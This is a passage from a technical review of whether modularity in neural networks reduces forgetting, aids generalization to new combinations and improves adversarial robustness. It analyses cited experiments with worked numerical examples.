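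The chemical almost eliminated forgetting. Of the season rules that a network had mastered, the median share retained from the season before was 91.8 per cent with the chemical and 29.6 per cent without it. A second measure was how often a network had mastered both seasons at once. Learning and remembering could normally achieve at most 400. The medians were 395 and 381 with the chemical, and 84 without it. A network could reach 84 without any memory, because the two seasons happened to have the same rule in 14 of the 80 test environments, and each of those 14 had six seasons (14 × 6 = 84).

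The connection cost made no difference to performance. Velez and Clune suggest that their task was too easy for the cost to help, but networks without the chemical still forgot, with or without the cost. The benefit that Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune found did not carry over to this closely related task.

To find out how the networks stored the two rules, Velez and Clune removed everything a network did not need for its performance and calculated Q for what remained. In the most successful networks, this working part usually consisted of two separate paths, one for each season. This difference was not visible in the complete networks, which suggests that connections with no function can hide functional modules.

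Velez and Clune then plotted the Q of the working part against the percentage of rules retained. Networks with a high Q forgot less, and they conclude that the functional modules prevent forgetting. But nearly all the networks with both high Q and high retention had the chemical, and most of the others did not. The chemical alone could therefore produce the correlation, as pruning could among the image classifiers.

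A made-up example shows how strong such a correlation can be. Suppose untreated networks have a Q of 0.2 or 0.3 and retain 25 or 35 per cent of the rules, with all four combinations equally common. Treated networks have a Q of 0.5 or 0.6 and retain 87 or 97 per cent, again with all four combinations equally common. Q and retention are uncorrelated within each group, but their correlation across all the networks is 0.94.

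Velez and Clune do not report a separate correlation for each condition. The best evidence for a relationship within a condition is a few networks without the chemical that also had a high Q and forgot little. These networks fit Velez and Clune's explanation, but there are too few of them to show how well Q predicts retention among networks that learn in the same way.

The timing of the measurement is also a problem. Velez and Clune identified the working part after the networks had been through all the seasons, using activity from the test that measured what the networks remembered. In many poor performers, the working part lacked a needed input or output, so its Q partly reflected the failure that Q was supposed to explain. To predict forgetting, a researcher would have to calculate Q after the first season and before the second.

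Their measurements of weight changes also suggest that learning in separate parts of the network could have produced both the modules and the retention. With the chemical, learning in each season mainly changed the connections that would become that season's module. If separate learning produced both, a high Q would be a sign that the method had worked, and raising Q in some other way might not reduce forgetting.

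### Two modules with a label for each task

Two papers from 2026 test imposed modules without using evolution. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* introduced the experiment in April, and Korte, Adriano and colleagues reported it more fully in June in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*. Both papers describe the same comparison, so neither independently confirms the other.

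The networks learn task A, then task B, and then return to task A. In each task, the network has to place each of six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. The winter position is always the summer position plus a fixed angle, which is the task's rule. Task B has new plants, and its rule can be the same as task A's, slightly different ("near") or very different ("far").

One design is a single recurrent network of 50 units. The other has two separate modules of 25 units, one receiving task A's plants and the other task B's. Both designs have a layer that turns the activity of all 50 units into the answer. The single network has more adjustable recurrent and input weights (3,100 compared with 1,850), so extra parameters do not explain any advantage of the modules.

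Korte and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2. With large initial weights (the lazy regime), different plants produce varied patterns of activity from the start, and learning can mostly rely on those patterns. With small initial weights (the rich regime), training has to build the patterns, which end up using fewer independent directions. Korte and colleagues counted these directions as the number of principal components, or main directions of variation, needed to cover 99 per cent of the variation in activity.

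They used 305 training schedules from an earlier experiment with human participants, 103 from the same-rule condition and 101 each from the near and far conditions. Running each schedule with two designs and five weight scales required about 3,050 networks.

When task A returned, they measured interference by the rule that a network's answers followed. For each plant, they calculated the angle between the network's winter and summer answers. They then fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions on the circle, one centred on the rule for A and the other on the rule for B:

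interference = 1 − (share of the mixture centred on A's rule)

If 70 per cent of the mixture is centred on task A's rule, interference is 0.3. This measure distinguishes a shift towards task B from a general loss of accuracy. It does not apply when the two rules are the same.

Interference stayed low in the modular network for every rule and weight scale. In the single network, it increased as the initial weights became smaller. The two designs performed about equally well with large initial weights or with the same rule in both tasks. When networks returned to task A, accuracy fell most in single networks with small initial weights and a far rule. The April paper found the greatest interference with near rules, while the June paper describes it as high with both near and far rules. Both papers plot interference without giving numbers, so the size of the modular network's benefit is less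 clear than its direction.

The example with one shared hidden unit helps explain the effect of small weights. If activity varies in only one direction, both tasks have to use it, so a change made for one task affects the other. With many directions, the tasks overlap less, so a single network already has much of the protection that modules would provide. However, changing the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, and Korte and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of dimensionality.

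### What the routing does

The modular network's low interference follows almost entirely from its design. During task B, task A's module receives no input. Its units have no biases, so their activity stays at zero and training cannot change the weights into or out of them. The only parameters that both tasks adjust are the four output biases. As Korte and colleagues describe them, the two systems therefore share very little, although the paper argues that the shared output layer keeps them from being independent.

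The same design that avoided interference also rules out most transfer. When the rule stays the same, the single network can reuse what its recurrent weights have learned, but the modular network's module for task B starts with no information about the rule. As expected, the modular network's performance at the start of task B depended little on how similar the tasks were.

Korte and colleagues nevertheless report that, with small initial weights, the modular network represented similar tasks in similar directions and dissimilar tasks in more separate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because if the tasks activate different units, their directions should be at right angles whatever the rules are. The June paper also defines the angle in two ways, one comparing tasks and the other comparing seasons, so it is unclear whether the reported pattern concerns the separation of tasks.

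Because the experimenters route each input to a module, in effect telling the network which task it faces, the main comparison does not test a modularity score. Two variations help to separate routing from structure. In one, both modules received all the inputs but still had no connections between them. In the other, routing remained but the experimenters added connections between the modules. Korte and colleagues did not calculate Q, but Béna and Goodman's formula for two equal modules gives its value for the connections among the hidden units:

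| Inputs | Possible connections between modules present | Q | Reduction in interference, small initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed by task | none | 0.50 | clear |
| Routed by task | half | 0.17 | still present |
| All inputs to both modules | none | 0.50 | weaker |

The first and third networks have the same Q but differ in how well they protect task A, while the first two both protect it despite very different values of Q. This pattern failed only when nearly all the possible connections were present. Q clearly leaves out something important, but the table doesn't give numbers for the reductions, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from routing.

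Routing also requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins. Korte and colleagues had two tasks with separate inputs, so they could assign each plant to a module in advance. A system that learns from a continuous stream of text or images would have to infer which inputs belong together and when a new task is similar enough to an old one to share a module. Korte and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to longer sequences of tasks and larger benchmarks.

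## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and new combinations

Korte and colleagues trained their networks on each task before testing them on it. A harder test uses kinds of input that a network has never trained on. Whether modularity should help on such a test depends on what is unfamiliar about the inputs.

### Three kinds of test

Suppose a network learns to name the shape and colour of objects in photographs. An ordinary test measures its accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. A shifted test might use photographs taken in fog, where the shapes and colours look different. A combination test uses familiar shapes and colours in new pairs, such as a green cube when the training photographs showed only green balls and red cubes.

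Separate modules for shape and colour should help most with the green cube, because each module can already recognize its input. They should help less with fog, because a shape module that relies on sharp edges will fail there however few connections it has to the colour module.

Separating shape from colour can lower accuracy on ordinary tests. If most yellow objects in the photographs are bananas, colour is a useful clue to shape, but a shape module that receives no information about colour cannot use it. The modular network would then do worse than a non-modular one on ordinary photographs, though better on a photograph of a yellow cube.

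### Does regularization work through modules?

According to an argument from online alignment forums, regularization helps networks generalize by making them more modular. The argument is based on two observations. Dropout, weight penalties and pruning, which engineers use to improve accuracy on new data, often raise modularity scores. Networks that evolved to be modular also adapted faster to new goals.

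Its supporters suggest a mechanism for each method. Dropout disables units at random, so the network works better if its parts can replace one another, which is easier if they are fairly separate. Weight penalties add to the loss for every connection, so training removes connections that don't improve performance enough to offset the penalty.

Dropout could also reduce modularity, because a unit that can't depend on any one input might learn to use more of them. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised Q, but it did so by producing near-copies of units. The evidence from simulated evolution is about how fast networks adapt with further selection, not how well they handle new inputs without it.

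The rival explanation is that regularization raises the modularity score and accuracy separately. A weight penalty makes it harder for a network to fit accidental details of its training data, which could improve accuracy even if the remaining connections did not follow group boundaries. If the penalty also raises the modularity score, the score and accuracy will rise together, but raising the score in some other way will not improve accuracy.

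To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change modularity without regularization and regularization without modularity. The first needs a training term that raises the score in an otherwise unregularized network. The second needs a term that holds a regularized network's score at the level of an unregularized one. If regularization normally raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the explanations predict these results:

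| Training | If modularity is the cause | If regularization causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 80% |
| Regularized | 85% | 85% |
| Plain, modularity raised | 85% | 80% |
| Regularized, modularity held down | 80% | 85% |

Intermediate results would mean that modularity accounts for part of the benefit. Each term needs a control that restricts the weights as much as the term does but ignores the groups. The experimenter should run all three kinds of test, because modules might explain success on new combinations but not on ordinary data.

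Filan and colleagues' results weakly support the common-cause explanation. Their more modular networks, trained from clustered starting weights on MNIST or with dropout on Fashion-MNIST, were no more accurate, although MNIST left little room for improvement. All of these tests used ordinary test data. Neither Filan's group nor Lange's held modularity constant while adding regularization.

### Learned masks and missing reuse

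To handle new combinations, a network has to keep different operations in separate modules and use the same module wherever the same operation is needed. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties, which they called specialization and reuse.

Their method finds the weights that a subtask needs. They train a network on the whole task, freeze its weights and give each weight i an adjustable number l(i). The weight stays switched on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−l(i))), which starts at 0.9. They then train these numbers on the subtask alone, minimizing

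loss = subtask error + α Σ l(i)

The second term pushes every weight towards being switched off, so only weights that reduce the error enough remain. The final mask either keeps or completely removes each weight, because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one. Inverting the mask removes the subtask's weights and keeps the rest.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. In another, the network learned two separate additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. All answers were modulo 100. The table shows how removing the weights for one subtask affected feedforward networks.

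| Network learned | Weights removed | Accuracy on that subtask | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | addition | 13% | 69% |
| | multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Two additions | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| | c + d | 21% | 92% |

The two different operations each had some weights of their own, mostly in the hidden layers, but also used shared ones. The two identical operations were almost independent, so the network had learned addition twice. Weight sharing seemed to depend more on whether subtasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same computation.

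The masks can detect sharing. When the researchers copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, making the two indistinguishable to the hidden layers, the masks showed almost complete sharing in those layers. However, a mask finds one sufficient set of weights, and there may be others. When the researchers removed one addition's hidden weights but kept all the input and output weights, accuracy was still around 90 per cent on both sums, so the hidden layers seem to contain other weights that can do the same computation.

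Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring different inputs to the same module in the same format. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it. Networks also reused few weights when they learned several versions of MNIST, each with the pixels in a different order. Only the first layer needed to change, but later layers shared less than 20 per cent of their weights until the network ran out of free weights.

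A network with a better modularity score can generalize worse. Suppose the network is trained on a + b using only numbers below 50, but on c + d using all numbers up to 99. If it uses one shared adder, it could compute 70 + 80 for a + b because it has learned that sum from c + d. If it uses two separate adders, it could not, even though its modularity score would be better.

To connect a lack of reuse to failures on new combinations, Csordás and colleagues used SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets. One set had only shorter commands, and another included "jump" only by itself. Each set contained enough information to work out all the rules, so if the networks had applied general rules, the masks should have kept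 the weights needed for the missing commands. But accuracy on those commands fell sharply. In the recurrent network, the mask trained without combinations of "jump" removed almost half of the output weights for that action.

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) distinguishes networks that combine modular solutions to subroutines from networks that match inputs to learned templates. The SCAN results look more like template matching, but they don't prove it. The masking penalty removes any weights that the restricted set does not need, which might include weights that a general rule uses only to track position in a long sequence. The masked networks also did much better on the missing commands than networks trained only on the restricted set, so some of what they had learned carried over.

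In image classifiers, the same method found weights that served a single class. Removing them reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in a ResNet, with little effect on other classes. Hod and colleagues had found no such specialization when they ablated clusters of units. Both results can be right, because two classes can use the same units through different weights.

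### A penalty derived from noise

A different penalty might produce the right modules when ordinary training does not. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete added noise to networks learning four independent functions, each with its own input and output. They based the noise on biological neurons, which are noisier when they are more active. The networks developed four separate pathways, but only when the noise grew with activity.

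Noise in a unit reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights. If the noise is proportional to the unit's activity h, the expected squared error it adds through a weight w is proportional to w²h². Qian, Liang and Fiete therefore replaced the noise with a penalty,

Σ w² h²

where the sum covers every weight and h is the activity of the sending unit. If the noise has the same strength at every level of activity, h drops out and the penalty becomes the ordinary L2 penalty, which did not produce modules.

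The two penalties can differ even in a small layer. Suppose two ReLU units have to pass on two independent signals, each spread evenly between −2 and 2. If each unit carries one signal, it needs a constant of 2 to keep its sum from going below zero, and its average squared activity is 5.33. The units could instead carry the sum and the difference of the signals, each divided by √2, and the next layer could recover the originals. These mixtures range from −2.83 to 2.83, so each unit needs a constant of 2.83, which raises its average squared activity to 9.33. The squared weights add up to the same total in both designs, so an L2 penalty is the same for both, but the new penalty is 75 per cent higher for the mixed design.

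Dropout also produced modules in these experiments, which fits the theory because the disturbance it causes is proportional to a unit's activity. Regularizers therefore differ in whether they create modules. If an L2 penalty improves accuracy on a task like this one, it must do so without creating them, which would count against the forum argument as a general explanation of regularization.

Qian and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the units of trained networks. With enough training data, networks trained with the new penalty did better than networks trained with an L2 penalty, and their advantage appeared as they became modular. Their explanation is that in a mixed network, an output may receive signals from inputs that should not affect it, and those signals must cancel exactly. Noise disrupts this cancellation, which a modular network does not need.

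This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison has the same problem as the forum argument. The penalty directly reduces the effect of this kind of noise, so it could cause both the robustness and the modules. The test also covers only noise inside the network, not shifted inputs or adversarial changes.

The penalty also requires a lot of data before modules appear. The number of examples grows roughly as D × m^D, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input. If m is 10, four inputs require about 40,000 examples and eight require about 800 million. The training examples came from across the input space, so by the time modules appear, the network has already been trained on most combinations.

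### Two quadrants of a disc

Qian and colleagues built the modules by hand for the test on new combinations and used only ordinary weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. The result is therefore evidence about separate pathways that match the task, not about the modules their penalty produces.

The task was to learn the height of a round hill, a Gaussian, above each point of a disc of radius 1:

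f(x, y) = e^(−2(x² + y²))

The networks were trained on the two quadrants where x and y have the same sign and tested on the other two. One network processed x and y in separate modules before combining them, and another was fully connected. A third had the same narrow middle as the modular network but a fully connected first layer, so it serves as a control for the narrowing.

The modular network was almost as accurate in the test quadrants as in the training quadrants, while the other two did much worse there. The same happened with randomly generated functions of this form and with training regions made of scattered patches. When Qian and colleagues varied how much of the disc the networks trained on, the modular network needed about half of it to come close to the right function, while the others needed nearly all of it.

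The modular network can succeed because f is the product of e^(−2x²) and e^(−2y²), each a function of one coordinate. One module can compute x² and the other y², and the later layers can turn their sum into the height. The training quadrants also cover the full range of each coordinate, so at the test point (0.5, −0.5), the x module can use what it learned at (0.5, 0.5) and the y module what it learned at (−0.5, −0.5). Each module outputs 0.25, and the later layers turn the sum, 0.5, into the correct height, e^(−1), or about 0.37.

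Now tilt and stretch the hill so that it forms a ridge along the diagonal of the training quadrants:

f(x, y) = e^(−2(x² + y² − xy))

The term xy cannot be written as a function of x plus a function of y. At both training points, (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), the height is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If a function is a product of one function of x and one of y, its values at these two points have the same product as its values at the test points, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A learner restricted to such products that fits the training points will therefore predict heights at the test points whose geometric mean is 0.61. The true height at both test points is e^(−1.5), or 0.22.

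Such a learner would also fit the rest of the training quadrants badly, so an engineer might notice the problem. More flexible later layers could improve that fit, but the training data would still not determine their output in the test quadrants. The tilted hill factorizes along the two diagonals, so modules could help if they received x + y and x − y instead. Even then, the training quadrants would not cover the full range of x − y.

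A network with the right modules can also learn the wrong function for the round hill. In a simple version of the error that Qian and colleagues describe, each module outputs the square of its coordinate, with a minus sign if the coordinate is negative. The later layers ignore the sign of the sum of these outputs. The prediction is exactly right whenever x and y have the same sign, but at (0.5, −0.5) the modules' outputs cancel and the network predicts a height of 1 instead of 0.37.

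About two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a function of this kind. The researchers plotted average error against the amount of training data after dropping the five highest and five lowest errors in each set of 20, so these failures do not affect the plot. They matter to anyone relying on a single network, because they cannot be detected from its training error. A structural score cannot detect them either, since the successful and unsuccessful networks keep x and y equally separate.

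### When learned modules recombine

Qian and colleagues gave their networks information about which inputs belonged together. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) instead studied when a network can discover reusable modules from examples alone.

They used hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network. In the simplest version, a task is a weighted sum of modules, each of which is a full set of weights:

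weights for the task = Σ z(m) Θ(m)

Θ(m) is module m and z(m) is its strength in the task. One hypernetwork, the teacher, combines a few modules at a time to generate examples. A student hypernetwork sees the examples but not which modules the teacher used. Schug and colleagues proved that a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve every new combination if three conditions hold:

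- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules, so no set of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

Suppose there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. These tasks cover every module, but the student may still fail to combine 1 with 6. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so the student can learn modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Adding the weights of modules 1 and 6 then mixes up units with different roles. Adding training tasks that combine 3 with 4 forces the student to use the same order for all six modules, and training on these five pairs is then enough for it to combine all 15 possible pairs.

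The proof assumes unlimited data for each task, so Schug and colleagues also ran experiments with limited data. They compared hypernetworks with two methods that have no modules, ANIL and MAML. ANIL learns shared features and a separate output layer for each task, while MAML learns starting weights that training then adjusts for each task. The hypernetworks were accurate on new combinations when every module had appeared in training, and the other methods were not. But the hypernetworks did worse than both when one module was missing from training, so a modular design can be a disadvantage when the modules are new.

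The hypernetworks also did better in two simulated worlds where an agent had to collect objects or reach goals. But accuracy fell when a task combined more modules than any training task had, and when the student was much larger than the teacher. The second result could be a problem for large models, although Schug and colleagues are unsure whether it applies outside their teacher–student experiments. They also cannot guarantee that training will find the modular solution, and in Mittal and colleagues' experiments it often did not.

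These modules do not depend on separate groups of units, because every module can contribute to every weight of the generated network. That network may therefore have a Q near zero and still handle new combinations, so a low structural score is not evidence that a network cannot recombine what it has learned.

A later paper, *Attention as a hypernetwork*, reports that transformers without built-in modules could also solve new combinations in abstract reasoning tasks when the models were larger and trained on more data. Increasing model size and data may therefore provide some of the benefits that researchers hoped to get from modularity.

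*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested hypernetworks on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles about transforming rows of coloured cells. In one test, the network had to mirror a row and then fill it, after learning the two operations separately. Giving the hypernetwork the task's identity improved its accuracy on familiar tasks but reduced its accuracy on new combinations and entirely new transformations.

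### Scores and accuracy on shifted inputs

None of these experiments correlates a modularity score with accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and there seems to be no published correlation of this kind for a standard benchmark. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) comes close. It proposed estimating a network's generalization error by checking how that error correlates with a version of Q adapted to layers, but generalization error here means error on new data of the same kind as the training data.

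*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* cites work by D'Amario and colleagues as evidence that more modularity improves performance on new combinations in visual question answering. The degree of modularity in that work is a choice of architecture, not a score measured after training, so the result is only indirect evidence on whether measured modularity predicts generalization.

Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, trained networks on several kinds of data and used a learned mask to extract a modular subnetwork from each. The subnetworks did better than the original networks on unfamiliar kinds of data. But the method keeps features that are useful across all the training sets, which could improve performance whether or not the features form modules. Testing whether modularity itself helps would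 require a comparison with a subnetwork of the same size and accuracy, with features chosen in the same way but a lower modularity score.

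## Graph structure and adversarial robustness

An attacker finds adversarial inputs by searching for a network's weak points. The unfamiliar inputs in the previous section were chosen without such a search, so a network that performs well on them may still fail under attack.

### Three meanings of robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. The three are accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered, accuracy on inputs with random noise, and performance after some units fail.

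Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size. Suppose a unit adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of 1 or −1. If every pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically shifts by 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change shift the sum in the same direction, for a total of 7.84, or 28 times as much.

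The gap is also large in trained networks. *Exploring robust architectures for deep artificial neural networks* (Waqas, Farooq and colleagues, 2022) tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Average accuracy was 62 per cent on clean images, 54 per cent with mild random noise and 6 per cent under a strong attack, even though the noise typically changed a pixel about four times as much as the attack was allowed to.

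Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's error under random changes to its inputs. An attacker looks for the rare changes that push the error above that bound. For the same reason, although the modular networks in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* tolerate noise better, this is not evidence that they resist attacks.

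A network's tolerance to losing units depends on alternative routes through it. *Decreasing-Rate Pruning Optimizes the Construction of Efficient and Robust Distributed Networks* measures this tolerance by counting alternative paths that are at most one step longer than the shortest. Redundancy does not necessarily protect against adversarial attacks. For example, a network with two identical detectors can still work after losing one, but an image that fools one will also fool the other.

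### Can modules contain an attack?

Modularity could make a network more robust by confining a disturbance to the module where it starts. For example, if three modules each process a different third of an image and the network takes a majority vote, an attack on one pixel reaches only one module, and the other two can outvote it.

Separation can also remove routes for an attack. Suppose an output should depend on 100 pixels, each with a weight of 1, but 600 irrelevant pixels also reach it, each with a leftover weight of 0.05. An attacker who changes every pixel by δ can shift the output by 100δ through the relevant pixels and another 30δ through the irrelevant ones. Cutting the leftover connections reduces the total shift from 130δ to 100δ.

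Most attacks change the whole image slightly, so they reach every module at once. The attacker follows the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output. If the network sums its modules' outputs instead of taking a vote, distorting the output of one influential module can be enough to change the prediction.

A more general objection is that adversarial accuracy depends only on the function a network computes, while Newman modularity (Q), n-cut and the within-cluster weight share (C) depend on how its weights compute it. Rotating two channels in the earlier residual-stream example lowered Q from 0.5 to 0 without changing any output, so every attack on the input would work equally well on both versions. A score might still predict robustness among trained networks if training tends to produce certain functions together with certain structures, but only experiments can show whether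 this happens.

### Networks built from random graphs

In *Correlation Analysis Between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks*, Ben Amor, Stier and Granitzer (2021) made an early attempt to relate graph structure to adversarial robustness. They generated 100 Watts–Strogatz graphs, which start as a ring of nodes linked to their neighbours and then have some links moved at random. They gave every link a direction, sorted the nodes into layers and used each graph as the hidden part of a network. They trained each design on MNIST from six kinds of random starting weights, which gave 600 networks.

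Ben Amor and colleagues used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel in a single step, here by 0.1, in the direction that increases the network's error. The One Pixel attack searches for one pixel that changes the network's answer when altered. They ran FGSM on 10,000 test images but One Pixel on only 100, because it takes much more computation. They also recorded how large an FGSM change had to be to fool the network.

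The table gives the main rank correlations, which Ben Amor and colleagues calculated after averaging over the six networks for each graph. A dash means they did not list a value. A node's eccentricity is its distance to the farthest node.

| Graph property | FGSM error rate | FGSM change needed | One Pixel error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.16 | 0.43 | −0.58 |
| Density | 0.32 | −0.17 | 0.29 |
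| Average path length | −0.15 | −0.30 | – |
| Average eccentricity | – | – | 0.33 |

With 100 graphs, correlations weaker than about 0.2 are not statistically significant. The results are also inconsistent. Networks with longer paths made slightly fewer errors under FGSM, which suggests more robustness, but smaller input changes were enough to cause errors, which suggests less. For density and the FGSM error rate, the paper's text gives a correlation of −0.26 instead of 0.32, so the direction of that correlation is uncertain.

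Ben Amor and colleagues did not measure modularity (Q). Their graphs would also have been a poor test of it, because on average at least half of the links had been moved at random, which leaves little community structure. Q would mostly have reflected density. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's formula gives a random graph of 300 nodes a maximum Q of about 0.56 with four links per node and 0.35 with eight.

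Density could also explain the other correlations, since adding links shortens paths. The number of parameters, however, is a poor measure of how the hidden units were connected. Every hidden unit without an incoming link received all 784 pixels, so most parameters were probably input weights.

Ben Amor and colleagues also removed connections at random from a fully connected network in 20 steps. The denser versions resisted attacks better, with a correlation of −0.62 between density and the One Pixel error rate. At least according to the table, density had opposite effects in the two experiments, although the second used only one network.

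### Entropy and curvature

Waqas and colleagues tested larger networks and stronger attacks. They selected 54 graphs from 2.3 million candidates and turned each into four types of network, 216 designs in all. Their method, from *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020), controls the computational budget so that differences in performance come from the graph.

Their main measure was topological entropy:

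H = log λ

Here λ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. If every node has k links, λ equals k and the entropy is log k, so a denser graph has higher entropy.

Entropy cannot substitute for modularity (Q). Suppose a graph has 64 nodes with 16 links each. Its entropy is 2.77 whether the nodes form two separate groups of 32 or the links are random, but Q is 0.5 for the separate groups and has a maximum of about 0.19 for the random links.

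Besides FGSM, Waqas and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step while keeping the total change within a limit, and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was 0.73 on clean images, 0.69 under PGD and 0.85 under CW. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, it was about 0.4 under either attack. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was not significant under PGD and was negative under CW.

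The ImageNet correlations are strong, but entropy predicted accuracy on clean images slightly better than it predicted accuracy under PGD. Waqas and colleagues did not adjust for clean accuracy. The effect of adjusting depends on how closely clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD correlate. If that correlation is 0.5, the adjustment reduces entropy's correlation with accuracy under PGD from 0.69 to 0.55. If it is 0.9, the adjustment reduces it to 0.11. Clean accuracy alone cannot explain the correlation of 0.85 under CW, but density still might, because graphs with the same computational budget can differ in density.

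The PGD search was also coarse. On ImageNet it took ten steps, each nearly eight times the largest change allowed, so every step ran into the limit. A finer search might have found more failures and could have changed the ranking of the networks.

Waqas and colleagues also studied Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbourhoods of two nodes. It is typically low for a link that bridges two otherwise separate regions, and they treat low curvature as a sign of fragility. Links between modules are often such bridges, so on this view, modular networks would be less robust.

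In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024) used a version of curvature to find bottlenecks, which are connections that carry much of the data to the outputs. On MNIST, bottlenecks were more common for inputs on which the networks were less robust. Because this comparison is between inputs, it does not establish that networks with more bottlenecks are easier to attack.

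### Superposition as a weakness

Superposition offers a more specific explanation of adversarial attacks. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value. An attacker can lower the reading of feature 1 by reducing that feature by δ and raising the other two by δ each. The reading then falls by δ + δ/2 + δ/2 = 2δ, twice as much as if each feature had its own neuron.

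Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in 30 small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often features were active in the training data. Rarer features led to more superposition and mostly to greater vulnerability, although vulnerability dropped where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

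Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from a real image classifier. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than in ordinary ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training might also make activity simpler in other ways. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they did not test whether reducing it makes that network more robust.

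In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition by narrowing the layer before a network's output. In a simple task, linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes were vulnerable, and attacks closely followed the direction predicted from the overlap between classes. With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Superposition was therefore sufficient for vulnerability in this task, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary in general.

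They then attacked vision transformers, using PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. On CIFAR-10, they measured how each attack affected the classes other than its starting class and target, and compared these effects with predictions based on the overlap. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap in this layer therefore explains little about attacks when the layer has enough dimensions for every class, though features may still overlap in earlier layers.

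Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate superposition from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds:

ψ = e^H(p) / N

N is the number of neurons, p lists each feature's share of the total activity, and H is information-theoretic entropy, not the graph measure above. Four equally active features in two neurons give a ψ of 2. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise the number of effective features while making the network more robust. This happened on simple tasks in networks with ample capacity, but on difficult tasks or in small networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features.

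The two sets of results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's small networks had only 20 units for 100 features, and ImageNet is a difficult task for ResNet-18, so capacity may have been limited in both cases. Still, a network can become more robust even if its superposition does not decrease.

Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features. In a small network with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attack was a tenth the size of the average input. By a rough calculation, the attack could change the input by a total of about five times the largest possible value of a weak feature.

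### Would modularity reduce superposition?

A higher modularity score does not imply less superposition, because features can overlap inside a module. Suppose a network has two separate modules, each with two neurons that represent three features 120 degrees apart. The modularity score C is at its maximum, yet the network stores six features in four neurons.

Modules might nevertheless limit how an attacker can exploit the overlap. In this example, only two other features affect each feature's reading, so changing every feature by δ can shift that reading by at most 2δ. If the six features shared all four neurons, with every pair overlapping equally, the shift could reach 2.67δ. This advantage nearly disappears if the attack is instead limited by the square root of the sum of squared changes, since the largest shift is then 1.22 times the limit with modules and 1.25 times without them.

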